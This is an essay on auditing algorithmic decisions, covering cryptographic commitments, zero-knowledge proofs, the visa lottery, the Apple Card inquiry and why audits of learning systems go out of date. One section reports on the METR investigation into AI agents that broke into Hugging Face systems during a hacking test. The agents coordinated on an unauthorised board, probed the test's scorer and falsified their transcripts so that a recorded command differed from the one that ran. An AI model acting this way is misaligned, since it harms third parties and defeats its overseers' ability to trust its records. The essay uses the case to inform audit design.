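Hash chains and Merkle trees protect records of past decisions. A lender can also commit to its decision rule before it makes any decisions. For example, it could publish a commitment to its code and weights on 1 March and begin taking applications on 1 April. If a court later ordered the lender to open the commitment, the court would know that the lender had not adjusted the rule to help or harm anyone who applied in April.

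Kroll and colleagues note that many US jurisdictions require certified voting software, but that officials have often used updated, uncertified versions to get new functions or corrections. A commitment to the certified version would let a reviewer check whether a machine's software matched it.

A lender can still publish a meaningless number instead of a commitment, or refuse to open a real one. The court would then know that the lender had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could assume the worst, as US courts may when a party destroys evidence. A lender could also publish commitments to several rules and later open the most convenient one, so a regulator would have to require a single commitment for each period.

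### Proving a decision without revealing the rule

A court can open commitments, but most applicants will never go to court, and the lender may want to keep its rule secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In Kroll and colleagues' scheme, the operator makes separate commitments to the rule, a person's data and the decision, then proves that applying the committed rule to the committed data gives the committed decision.

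Many modern systems do this roughly as follows:

1. The lender breaks the calculation into small equations. For the woman's application, one of them is 0.50 × 0.65 = 0.325.
2. It combines these into one equation between two polynomials, which are the same if every small equation is correct and different if any is wrong.
3. It adds random terms, so that a few values of the polynomials reveal nothing about the weights or the income.
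4. It commits to the polynomials.
5. Only then does the person checking the proof choose a random number, and the lender shows that the polynomials have the same value there.

A single check is convincing because two different polynomials of degree at most a million agree at no more than a million points. If the checker chooses at random from about 10^77 numbers, a false calculation has about a 1 in 10^71 chance of passing. In a published proof, a hash of the commitments can supply the random number, so the checker does not need to be present.

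The lender can prove other properties in the same way. Kroll and colleagues suggest proving that a credit decision would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed, by making the program calculate the decision both ways. The example lender could prove that reversing the postcode flag would not change the decision for an applicant with an income of 0.80, but it could not prove this for the woman with 0.65. These proofs take much more computation than the decisions themselves. The extra computation matters little for a model with three weights, but Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can be a problem in some applications.

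### A lottery that people can check

Together, these tools can establish procedural regularity, which Kroll and colleagues break down into four conditions:

- The operator used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controlled any random values.

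They illustrate these conditions with the US Diversity Visa Lottery, in which the State Department offers 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from countries that send relatively few immigrants. The Department sorts applicants into six regions by country of birth and puts each region's applicants in random order. It then checks the eligibility of a set number of applicants from the top of each list.

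Applicants have had reasons to doubt the results. In the 2012 lottery, the Department announced the wrong winners because of programming errors and lax management. Some people also suspect that the US government favours its friends, so a winner may face reprisals at home for supposed collaboration. The software appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, which supplies different ones each time, so nobody can repeat a draw to check it.

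Publishing everything would not help. Applicants want privacy, and if the Department published code numbers instead of names, it could assign the winning numbers to its favourites afterwards. Kroll and colleagues propose a different procedure:

1. The Department publishes a commitment to its software long before the draw.
2. It publishes a commitment to the data from all the applications.
3. It obtains a seed, a short random value from which the software calculates all the other random values it needs.
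4. It runs the lottery and announces the results.
5. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software and data produced those results.
6. An oversight body confirms that the software follows the law.

An auditor who has the seed can repeat the whole draw, but anyone who controls the seed also controls the outcome. If a favoured applicant has a 1 per cent chance of winning, a dishonest official who tries different seeds needs about 100 attempts on average, which might take a computer a few minutes. This kind of fraud has happened in ordinary lotteries. An employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for several US states, was convicted after he installed software on the computer that controlled a draw.

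Every source of random values has weaknesses. Someone could weight a die, or cool certain ping-pong balls in a freezer and pick out the cold ones. The US standards agency, NIST, publishes new random values every few minutes. Some people distrust the agency because it once approved a random number generator in which the National Security Agency had probably planted a weakness. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend combining several sources.

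Suppose the Department secretly picks 7 and publishes a commitment to it, and a public ceremony then produces 5. The sum is 12, and the seed is its last digit, 2. The Department cannot change its 7 after seeing the 5, and nobody at the ceremony can aim for a particular seed without knowing the 7. As long as one of the two numbers is random and independent of the other, the seed is random. The real values would be far longer.

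Even with a fair seed, the Department could cheat by reordering the applications so that a favourite received a winning value. Including something unique to each application in the calculation prevents this. It is harder to stop the Department from adding fictitious applicants and giving their visas to whomever it likes. Kroll and colleagues call this problem technically difficult and point to research on secure voting for possible solutions.

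### False incomes, missing entries and unfair rules

A lender that lowers flagged applicants' incomes before it writes the entries still gets a valid hash chain and can produce valid proofs, because the cryptography shows only that nobody changed the data afterwards. An applicant could detect the false income if the lender had to give her a copy of her entry and a proof that it was in the published tree.

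Applicants can also detect missing entries if enough of them check. If a share s of applicants check and the lender omits k entries, the chance that nobody notices is (1 − s)^k. With 5 per cent checking and 60 missing entries, this is 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent. This assumes that the lender cannot predict who will check. It might be able to, since people who expected a refusal may be less likely to look.

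Even a fully accurate record can describe an unfair rule. The example lender could commit to its postcode penalty in advance, apply it to everyone and prove that it calculated each decision correctly. It would meet all four conditions of procedural regularity and still refuse the woman because of where she lives. To find unfairness, someone has to choose a standard of fairness and compare the recorded decisions with it.

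### The Apple Card inquiry

New York's financial regulator made such a comparison after a public dispute about the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched in August 2019. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders described a similar experience. The bank's records could show whether it treated women worse in general, which no one could judge from two couples' experiences.

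According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the regulator obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch until the first complaints. It also read several thousand pages of documents and interviewed people who had complained. Its analysts used regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant.

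The example lender's approval rates alone do not show how much of the gap between postcodes comes from income. An auditor with the log can compare applicants with the same income, and would find that at incomes between 0.6 and 0.7 the lender approved every unflagged applicant and refused every flagged one.

The regulator found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes when they applied for the Apple Card. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. The bank could explain its decision in every complaint the regulator passed on, citing factors such as credit scores, debt and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one was named on the mortgage. The regulator did criticise the bank for poor customer service and for giving applicants too little explanation.

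The regulator's finding is much stronger evidence than the couples' complaints, but it depends on which applicants count as equivalent. If past discrimination lowered women's credit scores, comparing women and men with the same score would hide its effect. The regulator wrote that its finding did not disprove wider inequality in access to credit. The regulator's discussion of the regression does not list the variables, give the size of any remaining difference or explain how the analysts identified applicants' sex, so outsiders cannot check the result.

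### What the records of OpenAI's agents showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills and were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs their conduct from records. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

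They used these to establish that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They could date the main steps and follow how agents assigned work to one another. They also concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Nobody could have learned this from the damage at Hugging Face alone.

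After METR pointed out that the transcripts were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set, but some communication was still missing. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, though they describe these tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, but METR states that, except in cases it marks, nothing removed was important to its conclusions.

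The agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them for signs of cheating. Some made a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The true share could be higher, since a successful forgery might escape notice.

In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) warned that adversaries would target the logs used to audit learning systems, but regarded protecting those logs as an ordinary security problem. Hash chains and similar tools protect against someone changing an entry after it was made. They would not have stopped these agents, whose commands were already false when they entered the transcript. To catch false entries like these, an operator needs a second record from somewhere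 the agent cannot reach, such as the machine that receives its commands.

Records of what the agents did could not fully explain why they did it. A full investigation would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

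### Reviewing decisions after the harm

The main advantage of ex-post review over testing is that it examines events no one had to imagine beforehand, as both investigations did. Ex-post review also suits laws whose meaning is unsettled when a system goes into use. In a talk also titled *Accountable Algorithms*, Joshua Kroll pointed out that laws are often vague because a precise version would be politically or practically impossible, and that people settle disputes about them later, for example in court. A court can apply a new interpretation to an old record, whereas a tester can check only properties that someone has already stated.

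The disadvantage of an ex-post audit is that people may already have suffered harm. If 1,000 people a day apply to the example lender, half of them have the flag and incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the postcode penalty denies a loan to 50 people a day who would otherwise get one. An auditor who reviews the log every 90 days could find 4,500 such refusals at once. A weekly review would find the problem after 350 refusals, but it would cost more and give each analysis less evidence.

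How much this delay matters depends on whether the operator can undo the harm. Goldman Sachs raised the credit limits of the two women in the original complaints within days, long before the regulator published its findings in March 2021. The lender could reconsider the 4,500 refusals, though some applicants would have paid more to borrow elsewhere or lost the purchase they needed the money for. Nobody could undo the break-in at Hugging Face. When a single failure can do serious and permanent damage, an operator needs checks that work before the system acts, because the log can only help prevent the next failure.

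## Why tests go out of date when a system learns after every decision

A check made before a system acts can prevent harm only if the system has not changed by the time it acts. The calculations on testing kept the example lender's starting weights fixed, but in normal operation the lender changes its weights after every approved loan.

### From a test result to a later decision

The difficulty can be set out in four steps:

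1. A test shows how the decision rule in force at the time handled the test inputs.
2. In an online learner, each decision may change the decision rule.
3. A later applicant may therefore face a different rule from the one the auditor tested.
4. So the test supports a conclusion about that applicant only if the tested property survived every update in between.

Programmers know that changing software can invalidate old test results, and Kroll and colleagues mention the practice of rerunning test cases after each change. But a learning system changes without anyone editing its code, so nothing prompts its operator to run the tests again.

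Kroll and colleagues write of online learners that "any disclosure will be obsolete as soon as it is made". This is true of the weights, but the conclusions that an auditor draws from them can still hold after an update. If an unflagged borrower with an income of 0.8 repays, the lender raises w0 and w1, and the disclosed values are out of date. Yet the lender would still approve everyone it would have approved before. Because the weights keep changing, though, anyone who relies on an old finding needs a reason to think that it still holds.

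### One borrower defaults

Suppose an auditor tests only whether the lender makes the same decision for two applicants with an income of 0.8, one with the postcode flag and one without. With the starting weights, the two applicants score 0.60 and 0.55. The lender approves both, so it passes the test.

The flagged applicant then takes out her loan and defaults. To update each weight, the lender multiplies the error, 0 − 0.55 = −0.55, by 0.1 and by that weight's input. This lowers w0 and w2 by 0.055, and w1 by 0.8 × 0.055 = 0.044. The table compares the result with what would have happened if she had repaid.

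| | At the time of the test | After she defaults | If she had repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.245 |
| w1 (income) | 0.50 | 0.456 | 0.536 |
| w2 (postcode flag) | −0.05 | −0.105 | −0.005 |
| Unflagged, income 0.8 | 0.60, approved | 0.5098, approved | 0.6738, approved |
| Flagged, income 0.8 | 0.55, approved | 0.4048, refused | 0.6688, approved |

After one default, the system fails a test it had passed. It also now rejects everyone in the marked postcodes, since even a flagged applicant with an income of 1 scores only 0.496. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the flagged group's approval rate falls from 30 per cent to zero and the unflagged group's from 40 to about 22 per cent, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to about 22. Because the lender learns only from people it approves, flagged applicants can't be approved until repayments by unflagged borrowers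 raise the other two weights.

Mathematical proofs go out of date in the same way. A verifier could prove that, with the starting weights, postcode never moves a score by more than 0.06. The proof still holds for those weights, but the lender no longer uses them, and postcode now moves every score by 0.105.

An auditor who had the code, weights and update rule on the day of the test could have calculated both of the last two columns, but could not have known which would come true, because that depended on whether one borrower repaid. Kroll and colleagues make the general point that predicting what an online learner will do requires knowing how and when it will interact with its environment, as well as its code and data.

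### Tests that change the lender

The auditor's own applications are part of that environment. Suppose the auditor sends the same pair to the live lender, under invented names. An invented borrower never repays, so the lender records a default for each one it approves. The finding now depends on who applies first:

- **Flagged applicant first.** She scores 0.55 and gets the loan. After her default, the unflagged applicant scores 0.5098 and gets one too. The lender passes.
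- **Unflagged applicant first.** He scores 0.60 and gets the loan. His default lowers w0 to 0.14 and w1 to 0.452, so the flagged applicant scores 0.4516 and the lender refuses her. The lender fails.

The auditor sent the same two applications to a lender with the same starting weights and reached opposite findings.

When the lender's rule was fixed, a mismatch in a paired test proved a postcode effect. It proves much less here, because the two applicants face different rules, so even identical applicants can get different answers. Suppose both have an income of 0.75 and no flag. The first scores 0.575 and gets a loan, but after the default the second scores about 0.485 and is refused. If the auditor had given the second applicant a flag, they would probably have blamed the postcode.

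The halving search for the lender's income threshold also fails, but the error is harder to notice. With fixed weights, the search located the threshold of 0.60 to within 0.01 using seven unflagged applications. On the live lender, it begins in the same way, with a refusal at 0.5 and an approval at 0.75. The approved applicant then defaults, which raises the threshold to about 0.78. The lender refuses the remaining five applications, with incomes between 0.625 and 0.75, and the auditor concludes that the threshold lies just below 0.75. In fact, the threshold was 0.60 until the default and about 0.78 afterwards.

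Tests on a live system can also hurt real applicants, because the system learns from the fictitious ones. When the fictitious pair applies with the flagged applicant first, the lender records two defaults. It then refuses every flagged applicant and every unflagged one with an income below about 0.98, including real people it would have approved before the test.

The lender could exclude test applications from the data its system learns from, but it would have to know which ones they were. It could then treat them differently from real applications, as Volkswagen's cars changed how they ran when their software detected a laboratory test. The auditor could instead cancel each loan before the money is paid. Whether that helps depends on how the update rule handles cancelled loans, which an outsider may not know.

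The effect is smaller in a system with many users. Kroll and colleagues describe a search engine that swaps the first two links for a query when users click the second more often than the first. An auditor who kept clicking the second link would add to the evidence for the swap, but on a popular query a few hundred clicks would make little difference. Similarly, Cursor's Tab model handles 400 million requests a day, of which a few thousand test requests would be a tiny part. Real users, however, still change such a system between tests.

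### What a large sample measures

Auditors usually deal with an unreliable result by collecting more data. If the rule is fixed, they can measure the approval gap to within 1 point using about 19,200 random applications per group. If the rule changes while they are sampling, the same number of applications gives them an average gap across many rules, which can hide the gap under each one.

Suppose the lender's postcode weight is −0.05 for the first half of a year and +0.05 for the second, while the other weights stay at their starting values. Incomes are spread evenly, and equal numbers of people apply in each half.

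| | Unflagged approved | Flagged approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 40% | 30% | +10 points |
| Second half | 40% | 50% | −10 points |
| Whole year | 40% | 40% | 0 |

The lender used postcode against one group for six months and against the other for the next six, so the year's figures show no difference between the groups. A larger sample would only make the auditor more confident that the gap was zero.

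Pooling decisions from different periods can also create a gap between groups that no rule produced. A lender might ignore postcodes but approve 20 per cent of applicants in a strict period and 60 per cent in a generous one. If 80 per cent of flagged applicants apply in the strict period and 80 per cent of unflagged applicants apply in the generous one, their approval rates for the whole year are 28 and 52 per cent. An auditor would see a gap of 24 points, although the lender treated both groups the same at any moment.

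These averages are the right measure of how many people in each group got loans over the year, and a gap that arises from timing may matter to the people it disadvantages. But they do not describe the rule that refused a particular applicant in March, or the one the next applicant will face.

### Would smaller updates solve the problem?

The example lender learns implausibly fast, since a single default moves some scores by more than 0.14. An engineer could object that real systems take much smaller steps, so one decision hardly changes them and a test stays accurate for a long time.

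To see how much this helps, replace the factor of 0.1 in the update rule, called the learning rate, with 0.001. When a flagged borrower with an income of 0.8 defaults, the score for such borrowers now falls by

0.001 × score × (1 + 0.8² + 1) = 0.00264 × score.

The three terms in brackets come from w0, the income weight and the flag weight. After n identical defaults, the score is 0.55 × (1 − 0.00264)ⁿ. After 36 defaults it is 0.5001, and the lender still approves. The 37th lowers it to 0.4988, and the lender no longer approves. The pass at an income of 0.8 still expires, but it lasts through 36 defaults instead of none.

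In practice some borrowers repay, and each repayment pushes the score back up. If a share r of these borrowers repays, the average change per loan is 0.00264 × (r − score), so the score drifts towards r. If nine in ten repay, the score drifts upwards and the pass will probably last, but if four in ten repay, the average score falls below 0.5 after about 154 loans. An auditor who knows only that the updates are small cannot tell whether the finding will last, because the learning rate sets how fast the score drifts but the direction depends on how many borrowers repay.

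Small updates can also change the decision for applicants at the threshold. A flagged applicant with an income of 0.7 scores exactly 0.50 with the starting weights. At the lower learning rate, one default by a flagged borrower with an income of 0.8 reduces that score to about 0.4986, so the lender refuses the next flagged applicant with an income of 0.7.

The objection is strongest for a result with a wide margin, in a system with few updates and a low learning rate. It is weak for a busy system, where 37 defaults or their equivalent may happen within seconds. A low learning rate also means that a lender that starts with an unjustified postcode penalty will take longer to unlearn it.

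### Testing a frozen copy

If the operator cooperates, an auditor can avoid most of these problems by testing a frozen copy, a snapshot of the system with the update rule switched off. Both members of a pair are then judged with the same weights, so their order doesn't matter. The halving search finds the real threshold. A sample of any size describes a single rule, so the earlier sample-size calculations apply unchanged. The invented borrowers also can't cause a real borrower to be refused a loan.

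While the auditor studies the copy, the live lender keeps making updates that the copy does not include. If 1,000 people a day apply and the lender approves 350 of them, the copy is about 2,450 updates behind after a week. By then, the auditor may have an accurate description of a rule that the lender no longer uses.

How much this matters depends on how many decisions each snapshot covers. One version of Tab handles between 25 and 33 million requests before Cursor replaces it. A frozen copy could support findings about all of them, though the version would often be out of use before the auditor finished. At an approval rate of 35 per cent, each set of the example lender's weights decides fewer than three applications on average. A frozen copy of those weights is good evidence about those few applicants. For anyone else, the auditor has to return to step 4 of the argument and needs a reason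 to think that the property survived.

Switching off the update rule also removes part of what the auditor may want to examine. The copy would show a postcode penalty of 0.05, but not that one default can more than double it. An outsider with only black-box access cannot freeze the system and can test only the live version, with all the problems of order and interference.

### A bias audit repeated after a year

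Most evidence about how long audit findings last comes from commercial language models, which change far more slowly than the example lender's system. Companies may also change the filters and settings around a model between releases, while its weights stay the same.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same bias audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. The models acted as a venture capital fund. Each received a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, and decided whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name and university varied across 216 profiles. The names signalled gender and one of six origins, and the university was either an elite one (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country. Each model assessed every profile 25 times per run, for a total of 5,400 calls, and the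 whole study took 248,400 calls.

One finding, that founders from elite universities received more money, held in all 16 runs, across models from five companies. In October 2026, Facchini also tried six models on six different pitches, and the advantage was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all came from one model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Of the four models that Facchini audited in 2025, two had been retired a year later, and a third was no longer available on the platform used for the audit. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name. When it was given exactly the same prompts as before, its preference for elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested. Five weeks later it was 0.38, so the earlier drop was much larger than the difference between two runs close together.

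Facchini measured nine effects, including those of gender, origin and the university's country. In a joint test, they had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). When Facchini tested each effect separately, treating the 36 founder names rather than the thousands of calls as the independent observations, no change was significant after correction for multiple tests. So there is fair evidence that GPT-4.1's pattern of bias changed, but an auditor could not say with confidence which bias had changed. The 2025 records also lack the label showing which model answered, and Facchini repeated the run of each model in the 2026 audit only once, too few times to measure ordinary variation.

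DeepSeek's newer model shows how an old finding can mislead an auditor. The 2025 model invested in elite founders 7 percentage points more often than in others and, when it invested, gave them about €30,400 more. With its 2026 successor, the gap in amounts fell to €9,400, but the gap in how often it invested rose to 33 points. An auditor who rechecked only the amounts would have reported a large improvement. The two measurements were a year apart, so the study cannot separate the effect of the new model from other changes during that year.

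Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares the bias, but that the audit evidence applies only to one model on one date. The data fit this conclusion, though Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds. Facchini also chose a bias that was likely to be large and common to all the models, so its persistence is weak evidence that subtler biases would persist. The useful result for learning systems is that the direction and size of a finding can stay accurate for different lengths of time. An auditor who claims only that a model favours elite founders assumes less about later versions than one who also reports how much it favours them.

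### How customers learn of a change

A customer who relies on an old audit would at least want to know when the model changes. Facchini examined public documents from the five model companies and from Together AI, the platform that hosted DeepSeek's models. None of the contracts promised to keep a particular model the same. The stated notice for withdrawing a generally available model ranged from none to six months. Facchini could compare the promised notice with the actual notice in two cases. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six, although OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons.

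Providers sometimes change a system without changing its name. From 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and it announced this in a changelog. OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model. In July 2026, Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. Comparing the weights would not have revealed this change, even though the filter helps determine the answer a user receives. Facchini coded these documents alone, with help from a language model. Large customers may also have private contracts with better terms.

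### GPT-4 in 2023

An earlier and better-known comparison showed how much a single test score can change between versions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime. The March version was right 84.0 per cent of the time and the June version 51.1 per cent. The older GPT-3.5 improved between its March and June versions, from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

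GPT-4's lower score seems to reflect a narrower change than a loss of arithmetic ability. The June version called almost every number composite, which gives a score of about 50 per cent when half the numbers are prime. On a test of only composite numbers, it would have scored nearly 100 per cent. It had also largely stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6 per cent and the June version 51.0, so most of the fall came from the change in how the model responded to the instruction.

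Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that customers could choose between, so their result does not show that a model changed under a fixed name. More recent work comes closer to showing this. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through a name that OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

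Language models may answer the same question differently when asked twice, so a change in answers does not always mean that the model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that Chen and colleagues also measured this variation, and found that a single version disagreed with itself in 2.8 per cent of cases in one comparison and 7.0 per cent in another. On a second mathematical task in the 2023 study, 67.6 per cent of GPT-4's answers differed between March and June. Ordinary variation of a few per cent cannot explain a difference that large, but it could explain many smaller ones that an auditor might mistake for a change in the model.

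### New York's one-year audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* lets an employer rely on a hiring tool's bias audit for a year from the audit's date, even if the tool changes during that time. Neither the law's definitions nor those in the city's rules specify how much a tool must change to count as a new one.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. In the city's example, a tool selects 48 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women, so the women's ratio is 0.979.

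These rates normally come from past use of the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's guidance for employers, explains that the law sets no period for the data, although an audit that leaves out part of the history should explain why. For a tool that learns, this can lead to the averaging problem. If the lender's model with the changing postcode weight were a hiring tool, its impact ratio would be 0.75 in the first half of the year and 0.80 in the second, with a different group at a disadvantage each time, but the ratio for the whole year would be 1.00, which means equal rates.

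The guidance also lets several employers share one audit of the same tool, based on their combined data. An employer can rely on that audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Sharing an audit makes sense for a fixed program that works the same way everywhere. But if each employer's copy learns from that employer's own candidates, the copies will begin to apply different rules, and the audit will average over rules that companies were using at the same time.

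Employers can plan for a yearly deadline, and an inspector can check compliance by looking at a date. Some findings last a year, as the preference for elite universities did. But an impact ratio measures the size of a disparity as well as its direction, and size changed most in Facchini's study. That study examined investment decisions, not hiring, so it shows that the assumption that results hold for a year can fail, but not how often it fails for the tools New York regulates.

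Those tools may well change slowly. At Composer's pace of up to one new version every five hours, a system could have about 1,750 versions in a year. The example lender, at 350 loans a day, would produce nearly 128,000 sets of weights in the same period.

Facchini proposes auditing a system again whenever its model changes, rather than on a fixed schedule. This would work for a company that releases a few models a year and announces them. For the example lender, following the rule literally would require a new audit after every loan.

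## Why a log is harder to use when the rule changes between decisions

Nobody could audit the example lender again after every loan, so an auditor who wants to explain a particular decision has to rely on the log. If the weights were fixed, the auditor could replay the application and compare the results. In *Trust But Verify*, Desai and Kroll identify two problems with doing this for a system that changes. The auditor has to find out which version of the rule the system used for that decision, and many existing systems weren't built to keep enough evidence to show this.

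### Two identical applications

Suppose a flagged applicant with an income of 0.8 gets a loan and defaults. The next applicant has the same income and the same flag, and the lender refuses her. She complains, and the auditor finds these entries in the log:

| Entry | Code version | Income | Flag | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 | Approved |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 | Refused |

Both entries are accurate. The same code gave the same input two different results because the weights changed between the decisions. The first borrower's default lowered them to 0.145, 0.456 and −0.105, so the second applicant scored 0.4048 instead of 0.55. An auditor who sees only the two entries might suspect that a clerk had improperly intervened. To find the actual cause, the auditor needs either the weights at the time of the second decision or the starting weights and every update since, in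 order.

The history is better evidence than the weights alone. If an employee had changed the postcode weight by hand from −0.05 to −0.1952, the second applicant would also have scored 0.4048. A snapshot of the altered weights would reproduce her refusal, but an auditor with the full history would see that no default had caused the change.

Operators that never planned for an audit may have neither. Foalem and colleagues found that even developers who paid attention to fairness and privacy did not log measures of them. In *SoK*, a 2021 survey of machine-learning governance, Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues argue that risks become harder to manage when a company repeatedly retrains and redeploys a model, and that owners need a useful way to track versions. Kroll and colleagues mention capturing the whole environment in which a program runs, so that an analyst can replay it, but call this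 unwieldy.

An auditor can sometimes rebuild part of a missing history. The example lender must keep loan and repayment records to collect its money, and these contain most of the data used in its updates. But the records may show only the day of each event, and the order within the day matters. If the starting weights are also missing, each old decision shows only whether the score was above or below 0.5.

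### What "the same procedure" means for a learning system

An operator with a fixed rule can commit to it in advance and later prove that it applied the rule to everyone. The example lender could not prove this without giving up learning, since its weights are supposed to change. It could prove that each decision followed from the weights in use at the time, but this would not reassure the woman with the score of 0.4048, who wants to know why the weights used for her were different.

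The requirement of procedural regularity can instead apply to the way the rule changes:

| Fixed rule | Learning lender |
|---|---|
| The operator used the same rule for every decision | It used the same update rule for every loan |
| It fixed the rule before knowing whom it would affect | It fixed the starting weights and the update rule beforehand |
| Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce a decision | Anyone with the starting weights, the update rule and the ordered history can reproduce it |
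| No interested party controlled the random values | No interested party controlled the random values or the order of events |

Kroll and colleagues trace procedural regularity to the US constitutional principle that rules should apply generally and not target individuals. An update rule can satisfy this principle, because it responds to a default the same way whoever the borrower is. But the guarantee is weaker than it is with a fixed rule. The woman knows that nobody designed the procedure to exclude her, but she still lost a loan because a stranger had just defaulted.

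### Control over the order

The last row of the table matters because the order of events can determine who gets a loan. If two flagged applicants with an income of 0.8 would both default, the lender approves whichever one it considers first and refuses the other. An employee who can rearrange the queue can therefore choose which of them gets the loan.

The employee has even more control when outcomes arrive late, as they do at real lenders. Suppose the employee has two reports to enter, one of an unflagged borrower with an income of 0.8 who repaid and one of a flagged borrower with the same income who defaulted. A friend of the employee, who is flagged and has an income of 0.65, has also applied. The lender starts from its usual weights and calculates each error with the weights in force when the employee enters the report.

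| Reports entered before the friend's application | Friend's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.475 | Refused |
| The default | 0.336 | Refused |
| The default, then the repayment | 0.411 | Refused |
| The repayment, then the default | 0.381 | Refused |
| The repayment | 0.536 | Approved |

The friend gets a loan only if the employee enters the repayment, then processes the application, then enters the default. The lender would have applied its update rule correctly throughout, so an auditor who replayed the log would find no error. Officials could similarly rig the visa lottery by reordering the applications.

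The lender could prevent this by processing everything in order of arrival, as long as someone outside the company records when each application and report arrives. It could also enter all outcomes at midnight, so that everyone who applied on the same day would face the same weights. The employee could then help the friend only by holding back a report or the application until another day.

### Storage and replay

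Storing every version of the example lender's rule takes very little space, so an operator of such a system has no good reason to lose track of its versions. Three weights of 8 bytes each take 24 bytes, and 350 updates a day add up to about 3 megabytes a year.

A large language model is a different matter. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes 140 gigabytes per snapshot. If its operator updated it a million times a day, the operator could store fewer snapshots and replay the updates between them:

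| Snapshots kept | Storage per day | Updates to replay for one decision |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 140 petabytes | None |
| Every thousandth | 140 terabytes | Up to 999 |
| One a day | 140 gigabytes | Up to 999,999 |

The operator must also keep the data behind each update. Replaying a few hundred updates can be quick. A system that makes a million updates a day, one after another, takes less than 0.09 seconds for each, so the same machines could replay 999 of them in under a minute and a half. Checking every update from that day would take up to another full day.

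A snapshot that reproduces decisions may not be enough to restart the updates. Many training methods also keep two running averages for each weight, which they use to set the size of the next change. At four bytes each, these averages add 560 gigabytes, so a starting point for replay takes 700 gigabytes instead of 140.

Storing only the changes can take much less space. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) discusses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that leaves a large model fixed and changes only a small added part, called an adapter. If the adapter has a thousandth as many parameters as the model, each version of it takes 140 megabytes. The operator could then store all million versions in 140 terabytes, the same space needed for full snapshots of every thousandth version, and would not have to replay anything.

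Few commercial systems change nearly this often. Cursor replaces its Tab model every 1.5 to 2 hours. A 70-billion-parameter model on the same schedule would produce 12 to 16 versions a day, which would take about 2 terabytes to store. At that pace, an operator can keep every version and label each decision with the version that made it.

### Why a complete log may not replay

Even if the log records every input and update, a replay can give different results because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 when the first two numbers are added first, and 0.6 when the last two are. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models, split long sums into parts and may combine the parts in a different order each time.

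In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They sent one prompt to a language model 1,000 times, with settings that should always select the most probable next word, and got 80 different answers. The server processed requests in batches, and the size of a batch affected the order in which numbers were added, so an answer could depend on how many other people were using the service. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. The experiment used fixed weights, but training relies on the same kind of arithmetic.

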